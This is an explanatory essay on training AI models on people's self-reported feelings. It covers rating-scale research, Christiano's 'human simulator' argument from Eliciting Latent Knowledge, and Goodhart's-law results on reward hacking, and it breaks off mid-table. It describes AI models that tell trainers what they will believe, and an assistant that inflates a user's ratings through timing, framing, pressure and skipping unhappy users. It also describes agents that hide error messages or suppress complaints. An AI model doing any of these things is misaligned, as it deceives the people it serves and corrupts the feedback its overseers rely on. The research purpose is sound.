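One way round this is to compare medians. Rescoring leaves the same person in the middle, so the ranking doesn't change. But the median ignores how far everyone else is from the middle, which matters if a few people are in agony. Models are also usually trained with squared error, which pulls their predictions towards averages rather than medians.

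### The numbers predict what people do

Bond and Lang's argument concerns what can be proved from people's answers, and it doesn't settle how misleading those answers are in practice. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) start from the same worry in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, calling these ratings "made-up" numbers on a scale that doesn't exist. They then test whether the ratings predict behavior.

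Surveys in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia followed tens of thousands of people for 20 to 34 years. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the surveys recorded whether, by the next year, they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital. The lower the rating, the more likely the corresponding event was. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of facts about income, employment, education, family and region. Most of the margins were small, but the rating predicted British job changes much better than those facts did.

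The ratings probably could not predict departures if people picked them arbitrarily. The relationship was also close to a straight line, so a drop from 8 to 7 went with roughly the same rise in departures as a drop from 5 to 4. Kaiser and Oswald take this as a sign that people use the scale in a fairly regular way, though they say nobody knows how.

The straight line is evidence for equal steps only if the chance of leaving rises in proportion to the bad feeling, and nobody can check that without a separate measure of the feeling. The main analysis compares each person with their own average over the years, so it gives good reason to think that Alice feels worse when she answers 5 than when she answers 7, but little evidence about whether her 7 matches Ben's.

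### How uneven are the steps?

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked British and American adults how they had understood the 0 to 10 scale they had used to rate their life satisfaction. Participants saw a marker for each number, placed at random along a line on a screen, and had to move the markers so that the gaps matched their understanding of the scale.

The index here is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. It averaged 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, after corrections for people who hadn't bothered to move the markers far enough and for those who said they had meant the gaps to be equal. About 36% said they had wanted perfectly equal gaps, and very few people scored above 0.5.

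By the same formula, the scores 1, 2, 5 in the example above have an index of 0.5, and the scores 1, 2.8, 3 have an index of 0.8. Hardly anyone seems to use a scale that unevenly. But slight unevenness can change a result that was close to begin with, and the two groups were exactly tied, so any unevenness would separate them. At an index of 0.174, the middle answer would be worth about 1.83 or 2.17 instead of 2, and B would fall behind or pull ahead by 0.17.

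In the slider task, people describe how they choose their answers, but people are often poor at explaining their own judgments. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore ran a check that doesn't rely on such explanations. They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, then asked for their actual height. The index was about 0.14 for height, and 0.17 and 0.24 in two surveys that did the same for weight. Applying these results to happiness assumes that people use a happiness scale much as they use a height scale.

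They then re-ran the statistics from 73 economics papers on well-being, which gave 28,522 estimates of how things like income or marriage relate to it. About 60% of the estimates can change sign if answers can be scored in any way that preserves their order. With scorings about as uneven as the ones people seem to use, about 25% can. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed. The statistically significant findings that the papers relied on almost never changed sign under plausible scorings.

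So Bond and Lang are right that answers alone don't determine the direction of an effect, but for a clear effect, mild assumptions about how people use the scale usually do. The size of an effect is much less certain. For example, the number of dollars it would take to make up for losing a job can change a lot under different plausible ways of scoring the answers. This matters for an assistant that has to choose between a walk and a phone call, because even if it knows that both help, it has to know which helps more.

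### Calibrating one person's scale against another's

All of this treats people as if they shared one slightly uneven scale. To account for differences between people's scales, researchers use calibration. They ask everyone to rate the same thing, then use the answers to translate between scales.

The older method uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of made-up people. Suppose a survey describes a woman who likes her job but sleeps badly, and asks how satisfied she is. Alice says 8 and Ben says 6. If Ben gives his own life a 6, his 6 may correspond to an 8 on Alice's scale.

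For the translation to work, Alice and Ben have to picture the same woman, an assumption called *vignette equivalence*. They also have to rate her the same way they rate themselves, which is called *response consistency*. The economist Angus Deaton objects that people whose lives are very different from the woman's may not be able to imagine her situation properly. People may also fill gaps in the description with details from their own lives.

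Benjamin and colleagues found a sign that this could be happening. People's average ratings of vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for the pictures. The higher correlation could mean that people use the scale differently for questions about well-being, which vignettes capture and circles miss. But it could also mean that Ben gives the woman a low score because he imagines her with his back pain.

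Their own method can use pictures as well as vignettes. It gives each person a *shifter*, for how high their answers tend to be, and a *stretcher*, for how widely they spread them. Suppose Alice rates three circles 20, 50 and 80, and Ben rates them 40, 55 and 70. Then

Ben's number = 30 + 0.5 × Alice's number

and when Ben rates his day 65, that translates to (65 − 30) / 0.5 = 70 on Alice's scale.

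The calculation assumes that a straight line translates one person's answers into another's, which fits the data fairly well. It also assumes that everyone understands the calibration questions in the same way, which is more plausible for questions about circles than for those about a stranger's life. The weakest assumption is that Ben uses the scale the same way for his feelings as for the calibration questions. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question, so a general correction will miss a good deal of the variation. Such a correction did, however, bring people's ratings of their own height closer to their height in ordinary units.

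In their survey, the correction hardly changed how life satisfaction related to age, income and other characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. They corrected averages and other group statistics because a corrected score for one person is biased and noisy when there are only a handful of calibration questions. The survey had 18 such questions and took most people over half an hour. Two reviewers praised the method highly in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), but they reviewed an interim version, and a revised paper was still to come.

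A person's scale can also change over time. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that people reinterpret the scale as life around them changes. They estimate this shift by comparing how people rate their lives now with how they rate their past. After correcting for the shift, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the raw ratings had suggested that growing wealth did little for it. Their correction relies on people's memories of earlier years, which may make those years seem worse than they were.

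*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes a test that doesn't depend on memory. If people now need to feel better to give the same rating, the link between ratings and big life decisions should weaken over time. Alice, too, might feel better every day after a year with a good assistant and still type 7, because she has got used to better days.

### What a model learns from pooled ratings

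To get enough ratings to train on, a developer will probably pool them from thousands of users. Most research on detecting mood from phones and sensors does the same. Gao, Ananthan and colleagues (2023), in *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp*, reviewed 49 such studies and found that self-report was the main source of labels. They warn that these labels also reflect people's desire to look good, the order of the questions, and some people's habit of sticking to the middle of the scale.

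A model fitted to pooled ratings learns people's habits in using the scale along with their feelings. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, age, income, education and religiousness all predicted how people answered the calibration questions. A model with access to these facts, or to anything that hints at them, can lower its error by learning that some kinds of people give higher ratings, but the ratings don't show whether those people also feel better.

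This can change whom the system helps. Suppose one plan would improve Alice's day and another would improve Ben's by the same amount. On the scales above, her rating would go up by 20 and his by 10. A system that maximises the average rating would pick Alice's plan every time, because she uses more of the slider.

Subtracting each person's usual rating doesn't help, because the changes are still 20 and 10. Dividing by how much each person's ratings vary would make the changes equal here, but it would overstate Ben's changes if his ratings varied less because his days really were more alike.

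More data may not fix this either. In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of model on surveys of over a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even with hundreds of facts about each person, the models explained at most about 30% of the variation in answers. The rest could come from feelings that the other questions don't reveal, differences in how people use the scale, or noise. Some of the 30% could also come from how people use the scale, since the larger sets of facts included personality traits, which may affect how people answer as well as how they feel. Oparina and colleagues say that they are predicting answers and make no claim about the feelings behind them.

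The usual test of a model wouldn't reveal the problem because, like the test of the social-anxiety recommender, it relies on ratings. Suppose a model correctly predicted that Ben's day was a 70 on Alice's scale. Ben typed 65, so the test would count the prediction as 5 points off, and a model that had learned Ben's rating habits would score better.

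## Why training on answers favours a model that predicts answers

A developer who doesn't trust Alice's number could train the model to describe her mood in words. Paul Christiano worries that this training rewards answers that people accept, and that a model can learn to give them without describing what it represents.

### Three models of one evening

Suppose Alice feels lonely for most of a party on Friday. She smiles in the photos, messages the host that it was a lovely evening, and enters a rating of 8 before bed.

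Christiano starts with a model, M, that predicts what Alice will say. Some of the numbers inside M track her loneliness, because this helps M predict that she will take two days to answer the host's next invitation. But M outputs only predictions that someone can check. The developer can learn about her mood indirectly, for example by having M predict what she would tell her sister in confidence, but the output is still a prediction of a report.

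A little evidence suggests that representing a person's state of mind helps a model imitate them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes models that play the user of an AI assistant and also produce a hidden evaluation of the assistant, such as a rating or a thought. These models imitated real users more realistically than models given only a prompt, but models trained without the hidden evaluation did slightly better on one measure of feedback. The researchers also chose what the hidden evaluation would contain, whereas training alone would determine M's representation of Alice.

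The developer wants M*, which uses all of M's machinery and adds whatever it takes to turn the representation of Alice's loneliness into a sentence. Training that favours M* over M is easy to design, because M can't discuss Alice's mood at all. The developer can reward correct answers to questions that someone can check, and plausible, consistent answers to the rest.

Unfortunately, this also rewards a model that Christiano calls BAD. It uses M's machinery to predict which answer will get the lowest loss and outputs that answer.

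| Model | How it produces its output | Output when someone asks whether Alice enjoyed the party |
|---|---|---|
| M | Predicts what Alice will say | Her message to the host, "Lovely evening!" |
| M* | Puts its representation of her mood into words | "No, she felt lonely for most of it." |
| BAD | Predicts which answer the trainer will believe | "Yes, she had a lovely time." |

### Why both models can pass every check

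The loss can depend only on things the trainer can check, such as whether an answer matches the logs, whether it contradicts an earlier answer, and whether it sounds believable. M's machinery can predict these things too.

If the trainer asks what time Alice left the party, her phone recorded it. M* gives the true time, and so does BAD, because a false one would raise its loss. If the trainer asks whether she enjoyed herself, the only evidence is the photos, the message and the 8. A careful trainer knows that people smile through bad parties and might accept either answer, in which case the two models tie. A less careful trainer looks at the photos and marks M* down for telling the truth. So if BAD predicts the checks well enough,

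loss of BAD ≤ loss of M*

and the most that M* can hope for is a draw.

Christiano grants that a weak model may do badly as BAD because it can't predict the checks, and that long answers or consistency tests make prediction harder. But a better M improves both BAD and M*, and he expects BAD's loss to be at least as low as M*'s by the time models reach human level. The argument doesn't require BAD to intend to deceive anyone, because training lowers the loss, and an answer that only looks true gets the same loss as a true one.

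When the training labels are people's answers, a model minimizes its loss by predicting what a person would answer. BAD is then a human simulator, and M* is a direct translator.

### The human simulator may be simpler

If the two models tie, which one the developer gets depends on the training procedure's *inductive bias*, its tendency to produce some models rather than others. One likely tendency is to favour simpler models.

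Christiano illustrates this with invented figures for the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify each model. Suppose both models share a picture of the world that takes a trillion bits. The human simulator might need only 1,000 more, because the picture already contains people who answer questions, and the extra bits only have to pick out what they would say. The direct translator might need 10,000 more, because it has to include rules that connect the model's internal numbers with words like "lonely".

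The difference of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of either model's size. But a standard way to formalise a preference for simplicity halves a model's starting probability for each extra bit. Under that rule, the human simulator starts 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the direct translator, and if the two always give the same answers in training, no amount of data changes the ratio.

### The human simulator also copies mistakes

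So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that 5% of the developer's 10,000 labels are wrong. A perfect direct translator disagrees with those 500 labels, and training treats each disagreement as an error and adjusts the model away from the truth. A human simulator that predicts the mistakes can match all 10,000.

This applies only to mistakes a model can predict. If Alice's thumb slips now and then, neither model can predict which nights it will happen, so neither gains an advantage. But many of the errors that psychologists and economists have found in people's reports follow patterns that a good model of people would learn. People give too much weight to how an episode ended, some use only a few favourite numbers, and some may give the answer that others expect.

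Predictable mistakes in the labels can outweigh simplicity even if the honest model is simpler. Suppose the direct translator is simpler by 9,000 bits and gives each wrong label a probability of 1 in 32. It then needs 5 bits to encode each wrong label (32 = 2⁵), while a simulator that predicts the mistake needs almost none. After 1,800 wrong labels, the translator's advantage is gone. At an error rate of 5%, that takes 36,000 labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind then makes the problem worse, because each one helps the simulator on average.

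### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through the same problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a diamond as the example instead of a feeling. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align powerful AI systems.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI called the SmartVault that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and generates a video of what the camera would show next. People judge some of these videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the SmartVault carries out the plan whose video that model rates highest. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake while the video still looked perfect.

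To predict that video, the predictor must somehow have represented the swap. The developers therefore attach a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple break-ins, where anyone can see what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones.

In the simple cases, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers and get the same loss. Their answers differ when the thief leaves a fake. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there, because that is what a person watching the video would say. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

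Better labels help only up to a point. For example, someone could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching the camera, and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that copies the watchers gets those labels wrong, but a simulator that considers every trick a person could have thought of gets them right. It fails only when a trick depends on something no human understands, and the training set can't contain such a case because no human could label it.

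### When the model's concepts don't match ours

A direct translator has to turn the model's concepts into ours, which can be hard even when the question is only where a diamond is. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor may represent what is at every point in space. Translation is manageable in that case, because the reporter can find the point where the diamond is and match it to one of the person's descriptions.

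The translator may not be simpler than the simulator when the predictor is large, so Christiano and colleagues reject relying on its simplicity as a general solution. The translator needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole human view of the world. But the dictionary may keep growing as the predictor grows, and the human view stays the same size.

They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The imaginary people in this world can see only how many cells are on in each large block, and recognise objects by how the counts change. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, which grows in proportion to the object. A simulator only has to store how the objects behave, which takes relatively less space as the objects get larger. For large enough objects,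 the simulator can be simpler.

The mismatch could be worse for feelings. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. On a smaller scale, an assistant might predict Alice's ratings from her sleep, her typing speed and the day of the week, without any part of the assistant corresponding to what she would call her mood. A translator would then have no representation of her mood to translate, even if the assistant's predictions were accurate.

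Even if the model represents something like Alice's mood, it may divide it up differently than she does. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI represents flu viruses, but its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes illness. If ten guests fall ill after a party, they want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI shouldn't say that miasma was present. Alice's word "stressed" could be a little like "miasma". She may use it for a bad night's sleep, fear of losing her job and too much coffee, and a model that represents these separately would need a rule for which of them count. Christiano and colleagues consider this a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning in the case of miasma, and they leave it aside.

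### Nobody can open the vault and look

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly to avoid such problems. To show that a training method fails, they want an example in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete, even though it represents the truth. Whether a camera shows what is really in the room is not, in their words, "philosophically fraught". People understand the question, and in easy cases they can walk in and look.

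Their report does discuss happiness. For example, a future could look good on camera because the happy people are actors. But there the reporter needs to reveal how the scene came about, not how the actors feel. They also suggest that if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. That standard is sensible for detecting a catastrophe but less useful for an assistant, because even Alice can be unsure whether she was happy on an ordinary day.

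The easy labels for the diamond are facts that someone has checked, but even the easy labels for feelings are reports or inferences from behavior. The developer can't measure the error rate of these labels, which might be 5% or 25%, because there are no better labels to compare them with. The developer also can't test which kind of model the training produced. With the vault, you could stage some swaps, question the reporter about them, and then look at the pedestal, but there is no similar way to check whether someone felt lonely on Friday.

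Alice is rather like the operator in the trick of having someone operate the vault, because she knows that she was putting on a smile. If she honestly labels the party herself, a model that copies her friends' guesses will be wrong about it. A model that predicts Alice's answers will be right, but it will also reproduce every mistake and polite exaggeration in them. The developer has replaced a model that simulates her friends with one that simulates Alice, which is what M was already doing.

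### Would a burn provide a trustworthy label?

Perhaps some experiences are so strong that nobody needs to check them. If Alice picks up a hot pan, drops it, shouts and runs to the tap, the label "in pain" is about as reliable as the label "diamond in the room". Even Schwitzgebel, who thinks people are often wrong about their own experience, makes an exception for severe pain. A developer could collect thousands of such cases, and some where the person is clearly not in pain.

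These labels are trustworthy, but they don't separate the two models. We trust the label for the burn because the injury, the shout and Alice's own words all agree. Both models give that label, the direct translator because Alice is in pain and the human simulator because anybody would say she is, so more examples like this one wouldn't favour either model.

To tell the two models apart, the developer needs cases where people would give the wrong answer and the developer knows the right one. On Christiano's invented figures, at 5 bits per mistake, the developer would need 1,800 such cases to cancel the simulator's 9,000-bit lead. Some staged cases are close to what the developer needs. An actor could scream over a cold pan, or a volunteer could keep a straight face with one hand in painfully cold water. The developer knows the temperature and can label these cases accordingly, which penalizes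 a model that only predicts what a naive onlooker would say.

But they don't count against a model that predicts what a well-informed onlooker would say. Anyone who knew the temperatures would give the right label in both cases, because the developer got the labels by the same reasoning. That reasoning also depends on reports. A hot pan doesn't hurt a fully numbed hand, and we know this mainly because people with numbed hands tell us so.

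Extreme cases are also a poor guide to mild ones. We can reliably label a burn as bad, but that doesn't help us decide whether an afternoon was a 5 or a 6. A model could get every burn right by learning that injuries and screams go with pain, but this wouldn't help it recognise boredom in a meeting.

Christiano and colleagues suggest handling labelling errors by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some other answer is clearly better. This would protect an honest model from many bad labels. For the diamond, it might still leave plenty of useful training data. For feelings, people are confident mostly about cases like burns, where the two models already agree. If people are also confident that a smiling guest is having fun, this method penalises the honest answer when the guest is not.

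### Is it less work to answer honestly?

Christiano raises an objection to his own argument. BAD seems to do unnecessary work, because it computes what is true and then what to say. A model that directly output what is true could skip a step. Training that favoured less computation might therefore favour honesty, although Christiano warns that choosing the model that computes least, instead of the simplest one, could make the model less capable.

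Christiano and colleagues find this idea more promising than penalising complexity. Their human simulator has to reason through a whole human view of the world to answer a single question, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The translator loses this advantage if the human reasoning is fairly easy and the predictor is enormous, because even looking up an answer among 10 trillion variables could take a lot of work.

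The reply is even weaker for Alice's assistant. The SmartVault's predictor outputs a video, so a simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from it. Alice's model already outputs a prediction of what she will say, so a simulator can repeat that prediction with almost no extra computation, while the translator has to do more to find the loneliness and put it into words.

Rewarding a reporter for stopping early may not make it report what Alice feels. The idea behind the reward is that Alice feels lonely before she says anything, so a model that works through events in order should reach the feeling first. But her answer can be predictable even earlier. Christiano and colleagues answer a similar proposal with the example of a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. This settles what the watchers will believe before it is settled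 whether the robber will take the diamond. Similarly, if Alice types 7 every Friday whatever happens, a reporter that stops as early as possible could stop at breakfast and answer "7".

### Might honest answers come naturally?

Christiano says that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to generalise correctly. "Answer as well as you can" seems a more natural rule to learn than "predict what the person marking this will accept", and people's labels may be good enough for a model to learn it.

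Some experiments support this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained large models on labels that smaller, less accurate models had produced for language tasks, chess puzzles and predictions of which chatbot reply people would prefer. The large models copied some mistakes, since they often agreed with the small models more often than the small models were right. If a small model is right 70% of the time and the large one agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share some wrong answers. But the larger these models were, the fewer mistakes they copied, even though they were trained to imitate every label.

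This is evidence against a pessimistic reading of Christiano's argument, because a bigger model didn't automatically become better at simulating its teacher. But the large models had little practice at predicting small models, whereas language models have had a great deal of practice at predicting people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that its results may be too optimistic for this reason. Its early tests also suggest that students do better when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate, and saying "I'm fine, thanks" when it isn't true is probably one of the easiest human errors to imitate.

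Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They think a model may correct scattered errors in its feedback if the intended behavior is the simplest fit to the rest of the feedback, but will probably learn a systematic error if a simple rule captures it. Their main example of a systematic error is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user.

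One of their experiments shows what can happen in a tie. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The reward was deliberately flawed, so that always agreeing earned about as much on average as always being correct. The model started out agreeing far too often, with an accuracy of 52.6%. After ordinary training on this reward, its accuracy was 51.5%. The training gave it no reason to change, since honesty would have earned about the same reward. This is one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that a model's existing behaviour matters a lot in a tie.

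### Do the bit counts describe real networks?

The figures of 1,000 and 10,000 bits are open to criticism because nobody has measured either quantity in a real network. Training also starts from one set of parameters and changes them a little at a time, rather than searching through programs from shortest to longest, so it may never reach a simple model that is far from the starting point.

Real networks seem to lean towards simplicity in some sense. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which networks learned simpler functions earlier in training. But whether predicting Alice's answer is simpler than describing her mood depends on what a given network already contains. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter trained together with a predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's machinery for modelling people, which would make simulating them easier. A clear internal representation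 of moods might make translating easier too.

The bit counts therefore show how training *could* produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. For the diamond, the question is fairly open, because careful checking might bring labelling errors close to zero, and a modest leaning towards honesty could then be enough to produce an honest model.

The argument from labelling errors is stronger for feelings, and it doesn't depend on the bit counts. If Alice types a polite 7 after bad evenings, a model that learns when she does this will get a lower loss than one that accurately describes how she felt. The developer can't correct those labels without some other way of finding out which evenings were bad.

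## What happens when a system maximises reported experience

A model that has learned when Alice types a polite 7 can forecast her ratings well without affecting her evenings. But once the developer uses the forecasts to decide what happens to her, errors in her ratings that had been harmless help determine which plans the assistant chooses.

It helps to split the report into two parts:

R = E + D

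R is the number Alice gives, E is her experience, and D is everything else that affects the answer, such as faulty memory, her way of using the scale, or politeness. The equation is true by definition, because D is whatever remains after subtracting E from R. It assumes that feelings fit on the same scale as the answers, which is a simplification.

A constant D is harmless. If Alice adds 2 points out of politeness every night, the plan with the highest R is still the plan with the highest E. But if D differs between plans, an assistant can get a high score by picking plans that happen to have a high D, or by causing D to be high.

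### Picking the plan with the best score

Suppose the assistant has a large stock of plans, each with one score, and picks a plan with a very high one. Measure everything from the average plan, and let E and D be independent, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. R then has a variance of 2, and about one plan in 430 scores above 4. For a plan that scores exactly 4,

expected E = R × Var(E) / (Var(E) + Var(D)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2

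E and D vary equally in this example, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The plan will probably disappoint anyone who expected a 4, but it is much better than average. A plan with a higher score would probably be better still.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calling E the "goal" and D the "discrepancy". They find that when both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

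Independence is a strong assumption for feelings, since Alice may cover up more on bad days. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. If a and b are the variances of E and D, and c is their covariance (positive if they tend to rise together), then for very high scores the expected E is about this fraction of the score:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction above zero. Without that condition, selecting for a higher score can lower the expected E. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and a plan with a score of 4 has an expected E of −1. But Alice would have to cover up so heavily that her ratings generally went down when her mood went up, and a developer shouldn't have used such ratings.

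### When a few plans have enormous errors

Bell curves make extreme values very rare. If E and D both follow bell curves, a score of 20 most likely comes from an E and a D of about 10 each, because two values of 10 are far more likely than a single value of 20. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If D has a heavy tail and E doesn't, a score of 20 most likely comes from a D of about 20 and an ordinary E.

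In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if D is independent of E and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the expected E falls back to the average for all plans, the same as if the assistant had picked a plan at random. They also prove that if D is independent of E and has a light enough tail, and E has no upper limit, the expected E rises without limit as the required score does.

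A limit theorem doesn't show how soon the gains disappear, so here is a small example. E follows the same bell curve as before. D is zero except in one plan in a thousand, which includes a trick that adds 10 to the answer without improving Alice's experience, such as a question worded so that almost any reply counts as very positive.

| The assistant keeps plans with R above | Share of plans it keeps | Average E of those plans |
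|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.10% | less than 0.01 |

Choosing plans with somewhat high scores works well, but above a score of about 4, nearly all the remaining plans are tricks. R and E have a correlation of 0.95 across all plans, so a study of ordinary days would find that Alice's ratings were an excellent measure of her experience.

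If all tricks were the same size, the average would recover if the assistant could require scores well above 10, because only good plans that also included the trick would qualify. But if trick sizes have a heavy tail, there is always a bigger trick, so the average does not recover.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when a measure's error has a thick tail. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Nobody can measure this correlation for feelings, but an assistant that picks the best of a thousand plans is selecting the top 0.1%.

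The outcome is worse if large errors are most likely when the goal is low. In one such case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, pushing the score up drives the goal to its minimum. This could happen with Alice's ratings if the plans that raised them most also made her miserable, for example by making her afraid to complain.

It isn't clear that D has a heavy tail in practice. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores from two open-source reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic effect, and Alice's scale stops at 10. A limit helps in the example above too. If the scale had stopped at 3, every plan with an R of 3 or more would have tied, and picking one at random would have given an average E of 1.9. But a reward model trained on Alice's ratings may have no limit on its output.

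Light tails aren't a guarantee either, because the reassuring theorem requires independence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimisation can go wrong with only three possible outputs. The worst one initially appears 2% of the time and has the highest score, so optimising for the score makes it more common.

### Spending effort on the answer

So far, the assistant has only chosen among plans that already had scores. Now give it 10 units of effort. It spends x units on Alice's experience, perhaps by finding out what she would enjoy, and y units on her answer, perhaps by working out when to ask. Both have diminishing returns:

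E = 2√x and D = 3√y

An assistant that maximises R shifts effort until another unit would raise R by the same amount in either place. This happens when 1/√x = 1.5/√y, so y = 2.25x.

| | x | y | E | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on experience | 10 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Maximise R | 3.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Maximise R when D = 6√y | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Maximising the report nearly doubles the score and cuts the experience by almost half. Alice is still better off than with an assistant that does nothing, which would leave E at zero.

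In the last row, the assistant is twice as good at moving answers, so its score rises again and Alice's experience falls further. If it instead had its original skills and 40 units of effort, both E and D would double, and Alice's E would be 7.0, higher than in the first row. A more capable assistant can therefore be better or worse for Alice, depending on what it has improved at.

The calculation assumes that answers are easier to move than feelings. Christiano has similarly argued that sensor readings are much less constrained than the world itself, so it is easier to make things look good than to make them good. In this example, the sensor is a box on Alice's phone. If you swap the 2 and the 3, so that feelings are easier to move, the assistant still spends 3.1 units on the answer, but Alice gets 83% of the best possible experience instead of 55%.

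In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that a system will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that nobody evaluates if its effort is limited and the evaluation influences its behaviour. They expect this to get worse as systems gain more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Going from 4 tools to 20 raises the number of pairs from 6 to 190.

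By their theorem, the result will be worse than the best possible one, as it is in Alice's case, but not necessarily worse than having no system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about very capable systems. It argues that maximising a proxy leads to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, though a system with limited abilities can still improve on the present.

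The effort example limits the harm because E can't fall below zero. Real plans can make Alice feel worse, and a system that maximises R will accept this if D rises by more than E falls. For example, if nagging her lowers E by 2 points and raises D by 3, R rises by 1.

### The incentive to control D

You can draw the assistant's situation as a diagram, with an arrow from one thing to another if changing the first can change the second. One chain of arrows runs from the assistant's action to Alice's experience, then to her report, and then to the score. Another runs from the action to her report through D instead of her experience, and then to the score.

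A system has an *incentive to control* D if it can get a higher score by using its actions to change D. This requires the whole second chain. The system needn't have any wish to mislead Alice, because both chains lead to the same score.

A model that only forecasts Alice's ratings normally has no such incentive, because its output never reaches her. But if the app displays "We expect an 8 tonight" just above the box, the forecast can influence her answer, and the model can reduce its error by making her more predictable.

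Tests on old data can miss this influence. The social-anxiety recommender, for example, could not affect anyone's answers in its test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this problem for algorithms in general. They simulated a recommender whose suggestions change what its user likes, and found that optimising the measure could harm the goal even in this simple setting.

There are at least five ways for Alice's assistant to raise D:

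- Memory: it saves the nicest ten minutes of a dull outing for the end, or shows her a photo of the best moment just before it asks.
- Expectations: it warns her in the morning that the day looks grim, so an ordinary day seems good by comparison.
- Scale use: it asks about the worst week of her life first, which may make today look like an 8.
- Pressure: it mentions that a low rating will switch off a feature she likes.
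- Choosing whom to ask: if five users would answer 8 and five would answer 4, skipping two of the unhappy ones raises the average from 6 to 6.5.

Some of these can also change E. People still enjoy the nicest ten minutes, and a low forecast might make the day more enjoyable or spoil it with worry. Only the last one clearly has no effect on anyone's feelings.

Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, gives an example that also mixes the two. He imagines automated law enforcement whose goal is to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. It ends up suppressing complaints, hiding its failures, coercing and manipulating citizens, and giving them a false sense of security. Suppressing complaints raises D, but the false sense of security raises E, because people do feel safer. Feeling safer may still harm them, for instance if they stop locking their doors, but that is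 a failure to promote their welfare rather than a gap between their experience and their report.

### When people judge what they can only partly see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a related problem, in which the person giving feedback sees only part of what a system did. In their model, the person compares two runs of the system, forms a belief about what happened in each, and tends to prefer the one that seems better. With unlimited comparisons, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback then favours the behaviour that *looks* best to that person.

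In one of their examples, an agent installs software. It has installed one program and can try to install a second, with, say, a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 11 points in total, stopping without trying is worth 1, and a failure that appears in the log is worth −4. The agent can also hide the error message if the installation fails. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5.

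If the log contains nothing about the second program, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If they consider these equally likely, they would value an empty log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| What the agent does | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
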